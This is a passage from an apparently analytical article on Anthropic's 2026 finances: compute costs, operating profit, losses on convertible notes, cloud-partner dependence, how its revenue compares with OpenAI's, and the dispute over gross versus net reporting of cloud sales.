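Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that its models need. Compute and infrastructure cost it $2.51 per dollar of sales in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its revenue. That was four times as much as a year earlier, while revenue grew nearly fifteenfold. Rijo quotes the filing's growth rates as 300% for compute and infrastructure and 1,368% for revenue.

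Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the first in the quarters it disclosed. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter, so its operating loss for the first half was $693 million.

The profit lasted one quarter. In the third, operating costs rose by 66%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose by 47%, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company gave two main reasons, as Rijo quotes them:

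- It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones.
- It recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity.

Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also spent $5.0 billion on expensive compute, which it rented at short notice because it had too little capacity under long contracts. Paying 12% less for that compute would by itself have covered the loss. Anthropic had warned investors in the spring that later quarters might not stay profitable, according to Augment.

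Anthropic stayed profitable in the third quarter on its adjusted measure, which excludes donation matching and pay in shares, earning $2.46 billion. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Excluding donation matching is reasonable enough because it is a one-off charge, but excluding pay in shares is harder to justify because it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Pay in shares came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of about $415,000 for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

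The cash figures are more favorable. Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Parekh. At the time of the May funding round, Roytburg reported that Anthropic did not expect to be cash-flow positive before 2028. The two measures may differ, since "cash-flow positive" often means after spending on equipment and buildings, but the improvement came much sooner than most people expected.

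Anthropic's future bills are far larger. In the first amendment, it put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, or about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Rijo describes the commitments as stretching over the next two decades, but some of the largest contracts are much shorter. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for systems built on Google's AI chips. Spread evenly, those leases alone would cost $32 billion a year, nearly 50% more than Anthropic's entire compute spending at the second-quarter pace.

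Some of this spending should lower costs, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own. But the spending also makes the company depend on the growth that the run rate seems to imply, because Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers for years and many customers who pay by the token can stop buying at any time.

### Why the net loss is mostly on paper

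Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it cannot have spent $104 billion more than it earned, as people often imply when they quote the figure. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Most of the loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a startup $100 and may convert the loan into ten shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $30, the right to ten shares is worth $300. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the company must then record the debt as $300 instead of $100 and report the $200 difference as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything. When the investor converts the loan, the company hands over ten shares and the debt disappears.

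The faster a company's valuation rises, the bigger the loss it reports on notes and similar instruments tied to that valuation. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Changes in the value of these instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, and $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

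Subtracting the first-half figure leaves a loss of about $8.4 billion. According to Parekh, that loss still includes $8.8 billion of expense from the same sort of accounting, applied to agreements to buy notes. Without that expense as well, Anthropic would have made a profit of around $0.4 billion in the half year.

The charge reflects a real cost, but existing shareholders bear it and it doesn't reduce the company's cash. In the example, those shareholders give up shares worth $300 to somebody who paid $100. The net loss doesn't help in judging whether customers were really paying Anthropic at a pace of $47 billion a year. Operating profit and cash flow are much better guides.

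### Amazon and Google on every side

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Microsoft also supplies it with computing capacity and resells its models. PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and largest revenue counterparties, and warned that a pullback by either would hurt both Anthropic's revenue and its funding.

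Critics of such arrangements say the same money may be circulating. An investor puts money into an AI company, which spends it on the investor's cloud services. The cloud business reports higher sales, the AI company looks like a fast-growing customer, and the investor's stake rises in value. Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to know how much of that cloud demand would exist without their investment.

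Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39%, but Amazon does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a gain of $53.4 billion before tax, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

This objection is weaker when applied to Anthropic's revenue. If Amazon invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's servers, that adds $5 billion to Amazon's revenue and to Anthropic's costs, but nothing to Anthropic's sales. The money would inflate those sales only if it came back as purchases of Claude, for instance if a cloud partner bought Claude for its own use or gave its customers credits to spend on it. When an ordinary business buys Claude through Amazon, the money comes from that business, though Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, including Amazon's cut.

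The filing names Anthropic's main suppliers and shows how much it has committed to pay them. Rijo counts at least $269 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the October version. The filing also shows that the business brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, so customers' payments covered its running costs without help from investors. Most of the money investors had put in was still unspent at the end of June, so that money had not been part of any circular financing.

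The large cloud companies' investment in the May funding round was also too small for Anthropic's business to be mainly circular. They contributed about $15 billion. Even if all of it had come back as purchases of Claude, it would have made up less than half of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic recorded in the first nine months of the year.

None of this shows how much Claude the cloud partners buy for themselves, or how many of their customers pay with credits, so some of the revenue could be circular. The dependence PitchBook describes is also a risk, even if every sale is genuine. If Amazon began to favor another company's models, Anthropic could lose sales through one of its main channels while still owing Amazon for computing capacity.

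### The slowdown in the third quarter

Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 47% between the second and third. Compounded over a year, the first rate would multiply revenue about 36 times and the second about 4.6 times.

Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, because the same dollar increase is a smaller share of its revenue. That explains only part of this drop, since Anthropic's dollar increase in quarterly revenue also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

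The slowdown was sharp, but Anthropic had slowed before. Its quarterly growth fell to 48% at the end of 2025, then rose to 132% in the first quarter of 2026. Third-quarter growth was about the same as at the end of 2025, from a base more than eight times as large, and looks poor mainly in comparison with the two unusually fast quarters before it.

Price cuts explain only part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that they and contractual discounts reduced revenue by roughly $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers would have used just as much at the old prices. That assumption overstates the effect of the price cuts, because cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. Most of the slowdown must have come from slower growth in usage, which Mowshowitz attributes to a weak run of models and stronger competition.

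In the filing, Anthropic warned that it expects revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, as its revenue base gets larger and the market matures. Quarterly growth would fall again, to about 37%, even if October's rebound continued and the run rate grew 14% a month until the end of December. Fourth-quarter revenue would then be about $23 billion, up about $6 billion from the third quarter, compared with the $6.8 billion increase in the second quarter.

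## When Anthropic passed OpenAI, measure by measure

Anthropic passed OpenAI on run rate in late March or early April 2026, on quarterly revenue in the second quarter, and on revenue over the previous twelve months around midsummer. It will almost certainly pass OpenAI on calendar-year revenue in 2026. The dates differ because a run rate reflects only the last few weeks of sales, while a year's revenue includes months when Anthropic was much smaller.

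In each cell of the table, the leader's figure comes first.

| Measure | OpenAI ahead | Anthropic ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | Around 1 March 2026: over $25 billion to over $19 billion | 6 April 2026: over $30 billion to an estimated $27.5 billion |
| Revenue in one quarter | First quarter of 2026: $5.7 billion to $4.7 billion | Second quarter of 2026: $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion |
| Revenue since 1 January | End of March 2026: $5.7 billion to $4.7 billion | End of June 2026: $16.3 billion to $12.4 billion |
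| Revenue over twelve months | Year to March 2026: an estimated $16 billion to $8.9 billion | Year to September 2026: $35.3 billion to an estimated $27 billion |
| Calendar year | 2025: an estimated $12 billion to $4.6 billion | First nine months of 2026: $33.2 billion to $22.4 billion |

When Anthropic announced its $47 billion run rate on 28 May, it was far ahead of OpenAI on that measure and probably a little ahead on revenue since 1 January. OpenAI still had more revenue over the last completed quarter and the past twelve months.

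Anthropic's revenue is better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic has filed accounts. OpenAI is private, and apart from its statement in March that it was making $2 billion a month, nearly all its revenue figures come from reporters citing unnamed people or documents for investors. OpenAI gave many of these figures to investors itself and had no reason to understate them, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

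### Run rate

In mid-2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than three times Anthropic's. Efrati's *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue* put the two at $10 billion and $3 billion, using a database kept by The Information, a technology news site. The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported that OpenAI had reached $21.4 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic was then at about $9 billion.

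The same article, from early March 2026, has the last comparison in which OpenAI clearly led. A person familiar with the figure said OpenAI had topped $25 billion at the end of February, and Anthropic had recently passed $19 billion.

Anthropic then announced on 6 April that it had passed $30 billion. The newest press figure for OpenAI was more than five weeks old, so the comparison favoured Anthropic, as both companies were growing quickly. The Information wrote only that Anthropic had "likely" moved ahead, even after allowing for differences in how the two companies count sales through cloud partners.

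Anthropic is still ahead when OpenAI's figure is brought up to date. OpenAI's run rate had grown by 17% in the first two months of the year. At that pace it would have reached about $27.5 billion by 6 April, below Anthropic's $30 billion. OpenAI's own March figure was lower, at $24 billion.

Anthropic's run rate probably passed OpenAI's before the announcement. If it grew at a steady percentage rate between early March and 6 April, the crossover came in the last ten days of March. The run rate is calculated from the previous 28 days of sales, so Anthropic's daily sales would have passed OpenAI's about two weeks earlier.

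SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* announced the overtaking that April, comparing Anthropic's $30 billion run rate with OpenAI's $2 billion a month. The comparison was sound for run rates, but OpenAI had taken in nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic in the quarter that had just ended, so the headline was wrong about recognised revenue.

In late May, about a week before Anthropic announced its $47 billion run rate, The Information published new figures for both companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* gives them as nearly $45 billion for Anthropic and roughly $30 billion for OpenAI. That put Anthropic about 50% ahead, although a claim of "35% more" also circulated. The mistake may come from reversing the comparison, since $30 billion is 33% less than $45 billion. At $47 billion, Anthropic's lead over the same OpenAI figure was about 57%.

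By August, Axios put Anthropic at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI at $40 billion. The $40 billion figure came from an internal message by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. It was slightly newer than the Anthropic figure, so this time the difference in dates favored OpenAI, but Anthropic's figure was still more than 60% higher.

OpenAI was growing quickly too. Epoch AI put the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

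### Quarterly revenue

OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic's, Muppidi (2026) reported in *Sources* for The Information on 21 May, citing two people with knowledge of the financials. In June, The Information reported the same OpenAI figure from documents the company had shared with shareholders, according to a Reuters article by Dey (2026), *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic's accounts later supported the gap reported in May, so The Information's sources evidently knew at least one company's numbers well.

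On 18 August The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Anthropic's quarterly sales had topped OpenAI's for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and OpenAI had told investors that its own grew 18% to $6.7 billion.

Anthropic went from 17% behind OpenAI in one quarter to 72% ahead in the next. For the Journal's conclusion to be wrong, OpenAI would have to have sold $4.9 billion more than it told its own investors, which is hardly credible. (How much of the gap comes from accounting is a separate matter.)

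Berber Jin, a Journal reporter, wrote on X that the paper had looked at quarterly revenue because OpenAI had been "tossing out a lot of vague ARR numbers". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is another name startups use for run rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* quoted Jin's post.

The quarterly figures partly support Jin. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is an annual pace of about $27 billion, so the "roughly $30 billion" reported for May looks a little high, and Anthropic's real lead that month was probably somewhat more than 50%. OpenAI's reported run rate also looks a little high for the first quarter. If it rose from $21.4 billion to $25 billion by the end of February and then stayed there, OpenAI should have recorded about $6 billion in revenue for the quarter, 5% more than the $5.7 billion it did.

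OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported this first, citing one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg reported the same from several people, and the Journal saw documents on the results, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Bloomberg's sources credited the growth to new models, steep price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

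Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 70%, almost unchanged, because OpenAI's percentage growth that quarter was only very slightly faster. In dollars, the lead widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI (reported) | Anthropic (filed) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.731 billion | OpenAI by $1.0 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.555 billion | Anthropic by $4.9 billion |
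| Third | $10 billion | $16.956 billion | Anthropic by $7.0 billion |
| Nine months | $22.4 billion | $33.242 billion | Anthropic by $10.8 billion |

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on operating profit from the start of 2026. In the first quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion, while Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion. In the second, OpenAI's operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic made a profit. Part of the reason is that OpenAI pays to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

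### Twelve months and calendar years

OpenAI sold far more than Anthropic in 2025. It has published no accounts for that year, but the growth rates in press reports allow an estimate:

- OpenAI's first-quarter revenue tripled in a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so it was about $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025.
- Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled to $10 billion, according to Dina, so it was about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

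OpenAI's revenue in those two quarters totals $5.3 billion, more than the $4.585 billion Anthropic recorded in the whole year. If OpenAI's revenue rose every quarter, it was between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and between $3.4 billion and $5.7 billion in the fourth. Its total for the year would then be between $10.6 billion and $14.4 billion. The midpoint, about $12.5 billion, is 2.7 times Anthropic's revenue.

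By the same estimates, Anthropic's revenue in the year to the end of June 2026 was $19.7 billion and OpenAI's was about $19 billion to $21.5 billion, so it is unclear which company was ahead. In the year to the end of September, Anthropic was clearly ahead, with $35.3 billion against OpenAI's $26 billion to $28 billion.

Anthropic caught up sooner in cumulative revenue counted from 1 January 2026. At the end of March it was $1.0 billion behind OpenAI. Its April revenue was roughly $3.25 billion, based on the estimate used earlier to test the $47 billion figure, while OpenAI averaged $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. Anthropic therefore probably caught up by the end of April or in the first days of May.

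To match Anthropic's revenue for calendar 2026, OpenAI would have to outsell it by $10.8 billion in the fourth quarter. At an annual pace of $50 billion, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion that quarter, while Anthropic started the quarter at a pace of about $71 billion a year and was growing.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

For nine days in the autumn, OpenAI seemed to have almost caught up. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Anthropic's was about $71 billion at the end of that month, but the two figures did not measure the same thing.

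On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate had only been approaching $50 billion. Reuters confirmed this with a person familiar with the matter, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI later told investors that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion.

Nobody has settled where the $70 billion came from:

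- Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, described it as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales, because investors wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method.
- The Financial Times also called it an attempt at a direct comparison, and said OpenAI's own investors had made it.
- KSL has Reuters' version, in which OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event.
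- CNN's source said the figure did not come from OpenAI, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.
- Dina also quotes The Information, whose source traced it to one unnamed investor. That investor made an estimate after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

Given Friar's 70% growth figure, OpenAI's own books fit a run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. A run rate of $50 billion implies about $29 billion at the end of June, close to OpenAI's average annualized pace of $27 billion in the second quarter. A run rate of $70 billion implies $41 billion at the end of June, which would have required an enormous jump in the last weeks of the quarter. Anyone with the Journal's August figures could have seen that $70 billion was too high by OpenAI's usual method.

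Axios' figure of "almost $70 billion" could also be the result of a simple mistake rather than a change of accounting method. Reporters had put OpenAI at $40 billion in August, and an investor who applied Friar's 70% growth rate to that figure, instead of to the lower one for June, would have got $68 billion. This is a guess, but it fits The Information's account.

The August figure included revenue OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. This probably inflated the figure only slightly, because steady growth from $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September would have reached about $38 billion in mid-August.

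### The autumn figures

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its run rate at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources. The sources blamed the stall at least partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

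A shortfall of 20% means OpenAI had hoped to be at about $62 billion by then. In October it had told investors to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg. To get there from $50 billion, it would have to grow 40% in December.

The table puts the run-rate figures for OpenAI in order, with the closest available figure for Anthropic.

| Date of OpenAI's figure | OpenAI | Who reported it, and from what | Anthropic |
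|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $10 billion | Efrati, from The Information's database | $3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information, two people | about $9 billion |
| End of February 2026 | over $25 billion | The Information, one person | over $19 billion (early March) |
| March 2026 | $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | OpenAI | over $30 billion (6 April) |
| May 2026 | roughly $30 billion | The Information, via The Decoder | nearly $45 billion |
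| August 2026 | $40 billion | Axios, from Brockman's message | $65 billion (end of July) |
| End of September 2026 | roughly $50 billion | Financial Times and Reuters; OpenAI to investors | about $71 billion |
| End of November 2026 | roughly $50 billion | Wall Street Journal, via Forlini | about $81 billion (31 October) |

Anthropic's lead shrank over the summer, from more than 60% around the start of August to about 42% at the end of September, while its growth was slow and OpenAI's was fast. By the end of October, the lead was back above 60% if OpenAI was still at $50 billion. The last row probably understates the lead, because Anthropic's figure is a month older than OpenAI's.

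### Amodei's prediction

In a Fortune cover story in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely" outcome (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). He added that it was better to have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue brings in money while a data centre costs money.

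The prediction came true on run rate in about four months, and on quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It was a bold prediction, because OpenAI's run rate was well over twice Anthropic's at the time. It was also bolder than Anthropic's own plan, which in mid-December projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, according to The Information. At that level, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI only if OpenAI grew by less than 50% in a year, after more than tripling in 2025.

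But extrapolating from growth in 2025 would have led to the same prediction. At that year's growth rate, Anthropic's run rate would have reached $81 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's, which grew from $6 billion to $20 billion in 2025 according to KSL, would have reached about $67 billion. Anthropic actually reached $81 billion by the end of October, two months early, while OpenAI was at about $50 billion in November. So Anthropic's lead is this large partly because OpenAI's growth has slowed.

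### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has mostly avoided commenting on the comparison. It did not immediately reply to PYMNTS in August or respond to Reuters in October, and it declined to comment to Bloomberg in October and November. According to The Information, OpenAI did not dispute the earlier, higher figures.

After the weak second quarter, OpenAI told its investors that growth had picked up since it launched new models in July. Revenue from business customers rose 32% that month, according to a New York Times report quoted by The Next Web, and Friar said that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from businesses. In March, the share was a little over 40%.

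When the Journal reported in December that growth had stalled, OpenAI told Fortune that it was an "increasingly diversified business" whose enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, and that its advertising was "scaling rapidly". It also pointed to its cybersecurity products. All of this may be true, but the doubling happened before the two flat months the Journal described, so it doesn't contradict the report.

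OpenAI also declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage-based sales, but gives no source for this. That method would resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. It will then have to file its own accounts, which readers can use to check the figures it gave investors in 2026.

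## How the two companies count sales made through cloud providers

After any plausible correction for accounting differences, Anthropic still led OpenAI in May, but it may not have led in early April. The two companies annualize their sales in much the same way. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances told The Information in March that the company multiplies its revenue from a recent four-week period by 13. Anthropic's formula gives nearly the same result. The companies differ in how much of a payment they count when the customer buys through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

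### A $100 sale, counted two ways

When a business buys $100 of Claude usage through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut, say $25, among its sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. This is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for sales through Microsoft's Azure, so if the business spends $100 on OpenAI's models there, OpenAI records only the $20 that Microsoft passes on to it.

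The $25 is invented, because the cut varies from one partnership to another, as Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, noted. If we also assume that the computing costs Anthropic $40, the same sale looks like this under each method:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Provider's cut, as an expense | $25 | none |
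| Profit | $35 | $35 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |

The choice does not change the profit in dollars or the cash in the bank. Gross reporting makes the company look bigger and less profitable for its size, except in its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Investors in software companies pay close attention to that figure. Because Anthropic puts the provider's cut under sales and marketing, its gross margin on this sale is 60%, compared with 47% under net reporting.

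Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that the distinction matters considerably to investors valuing the company. At the May valuation of $965 billion, investors paid about 21 times the announced run rate. If a tenth of that run rate belonged to cloud providers, they paid about 23 times the rest.

OpenAI reports some revenue net, but according to The Decoder's summary, it does not deduct the 20% of its own revenue that it owes Microsoft. When OpenAI sells $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions directly, it therefore records $100, although $20 goes to Microsoft.

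### The rule on principals and agents

Under US accounting rules, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes, how much revenue a company records from a sale depends on whether it controls the product or service before it reaches the customer. If it does, it is a principal and records the whole price; otherwise, it is an agent and records only its fee. The board clarified this test in 2016, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB clarifies revenue recognition issue*. Strategic Finance's *Revenue recognition update* describes the principal as providing the service and the agent as arranging for somebody else to provide it.

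A bookshop that buys a book for $15 and sells it for $20 is a principal and counts the full $20 as revenue, while a website that lists another shop's book for a $5 commission is an agent and counts only the $5.

Whether the company in the middle is an agent or a principal also affects what the supplier records. If Amazon is an agent when it sells Claude, Anthropic has sold $100 of Claude to the business and paid Amazon a commission. If Amazon is the principal, Anthropic's customer is Amazon, and Anthropic's revenue is whatever Amazon pays it. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in Azure sales and itself as a supplier, so its $20 is more like a royalty than an agent's fee.

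Control is hard to observe, so the rule lists three signs of it. A company doesn't have to show all three, and how much each one counts depends on the contract.

- **Responsibility.** The principal is the company that has to make good on the promise to the customer. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the question is who really controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as that company, since it makes the model. A sceptic could answer that a business which buys through Amazon may get its bill, its security controls and its technical support from Amazon.
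- **Price.** The principal usually has some freedom to set the price. According to remio, a software vendor's blog and a weak source for this, Anthropic makes that argument about its cloud sales.
- **Inventory risk.** The principal usually bears the loss if the goods don't sell. Nobody can store tokens in a warehouse, so the nearest equivalent is paying for computing capacity before there are customers for it. Anthropic has committed itself to a great deal of capacity. What matters here, though, is who pays for the servers that answer a cloud customer's requests. If the cloud provider does, this sign points to the provider.

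KSM's *Principal versus agent* points out that the risk that a customer won't pay is no longer a sign of control. It therefore makes no difference that the cloud company collects the money.

A company in the middle can also become a principal by combining a supplier's goods or services with its own. This is probably the best argument against Anthropic's method. A cloud provider could say that it combines a model with servers, security and billing and sells the result as its own service. Anthropic could reply that customers want Claude and would not accept another model.

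The board issued its 2016 clarification partly because companies were unsure how to apply the signs of control, according to Deloitte's *FASB Clarifies the New Revenue Standard's Principal-Versus-Agent Guidance*. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have different contracts, and Microsoft keeps 80% of what customers spend on OpenAI's models through Azure. The size of the split is not one of the tests, but a company that keeps 80% doesn't look much like a broker working for a commission. Both Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore be following the rules.

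### What the regulator has seen

The S-1 confirmed that Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on company filings. The auditor of the full-year accounts also had to judge whether the company's methods follow US rules.

SEC staff had also been able to question the method since June, when Anthropic sent them its confidential draft. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, switched from gross to net reporting during the SEC's review of its own listing in 2011, which cut its reported revenue for the previous year by more than half. Anthropic went public without making such a change. Rijo noted that the first amendment to Anthropic's filing did not answer comments from SEC staff.

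This suggests that the regulator found gross reporting acceptable, though it doesn't prove that the staff agreed with Anthropic's reasoning. The review letters should show what the staff asked and how Anthropic justified its approach. The SEC publishes such letters at least 20 business days after it finishes a review, so they are not due before mid-December 2026.

### OpenAI's objection

The $8 billion figure first appeared on 10 April 2026, four days after Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, cited a person familiar with the numbers in reporting that the two accounting methods produced "a discrepancy of up to $8 billion in annualized revenue". The discrepancy was the amount OpenAI would add to its run rate if it counted cloud sales gross.

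Two days later Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high because of how it counted revenue shared with cloud partners, according to Nusca's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI exec reveals new strategy in leaked memo* reports that the memo objected to "grossing up" the revenue shared with Google and Amazon. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quotes the memo as calling the run rate "inflated" and accusing Anthropic of making its "revenue look bigger than it is". The Verge obtained the memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

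Semafor's $8 billion would be added to OpenAI's figure, while the memo's $8 billion would be subtracted from Anthropic's. The first depends on Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models and the second on what Anthropic's partners keep, so there is no reason for the two to be equal. Neither Nusca nor Axios gives a calculation for the memo's number. The match may be a coincidence, or somebody at OpenAI may have taken a figure for the gap between the two methods and treated all of it as Anthropic's exaggeration.

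Semafor's version is plausible. If OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar spent through Azure, leaving out $8 billion a year means Azure sales of $10 billion a year. Leaked figures that The Decoder reported and neither company has confirmed allow a rough check. OpenAI's net payments to Microsoft were reportedly $866 million in the first three quarters of 2025, after Microsoft subtracted the 20% it owed OpenAI on sales through Azure and the Bing search engine. OpenAI's revenue in those quarters was probably between $7.2 billion and $8.7 billion, and 20% of that is $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. The difference implies that Microsoft owed OpenAI $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion, which would put Azure and Bing sales at $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Those sales would have had to double to reach $10 billion by the spring of 2026, which is about how fast OpenAI's revenue grew.

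If OpenAI had counted sales through cloud providers gross, its run rate in April would have been up to $33 billion, based on the $25 billion reported for the end of February. That is more than Anthropic's $30 billion, so Albergotti concluded that Anthropic had not yet passed OpenAI. Dresser's version gives the same ranking, because subtracting $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion leaves $22 billion, less than OpenAI's $25 billion.

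But the memo's complaint also applies to OpenAI's own figures. If a run rate should exclude money that a company pays its partners, then OpenAI should exclude the 20% of its direct sales that it pays Microsoft. That would have cut its run rate from $25 billion to about $20 billion, below even Dresser's figure for Anthropic. Accounting rules don't require this, because a person who subscribes to ChatGPT is buying from OpenAI, regardless of what OpenAI then owes Microsoft. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its cloud customers.

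Dresser also had an interest in how these sales are counted. The same memo promoted OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon, which sells Claude alongside OpenAI's models, and called demand there "frankly staggering". OpenAI will have to decide whether it or Amazon is the principal in those sales.

### The reply, and what the accounts allow

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the memo when Axios asked in April. In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by only about 6% to 10%. Dresser's $8 billion was 27% of the April run rate, about three or four times the source's estimate.

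Net reporting reduces revenue by the share that comes through cloud providers multiplied by the fraction the providers keep. If they keep 25%, a reduction of 6% to 10% means that 24% to 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through them, which is plausible. A 27% reduction would be impossible at that fee, even if Anthropic sold everything through the providers. About a fifth of its revenue comes from subscriptions, and if Anthropic sells those directly, a 27% reduction would require the providers to keep at least a third of all other sales.

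Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter set an upper limit on what they can have kept:

- Operating costs were $10.6 billion.
- Compute took about $5.5 billion of that.
- The items that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted profit, mainly pay in shares, took about $1.2 billion.

The remaining $3.8 billion had to cover the cloud providers' cut, cash salaries, advertising, rent, lawyers and everything else. Even if the providers had taken all of it, or 33% of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic's net revenue would have been about $7.7 billion, $1 billion more than the $6.7 billion OpenAI reported to investors. So Anthropic's lead in the second quarter does not depend on either side's estimate.

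The accounts don't show which estimate is better. At 27% of revenue, the providers would have taken $3.1 billion, leaving $0.7 billion to run a company of about 5,300 people for three months, which is tight but possible. At 6% to 10%, they would have taken $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion, leaving roughly $3 billion for other costs. A company of this size would need large expenses besides salaries to spend that much. The 6% to 10% range is probably closer, because it comes from somebody who knows Anthropic's finances and doesn't require an extreme assumption about fees. But this source is anonymous and may well want Anthropic to look good.

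### The comparison after adjustment

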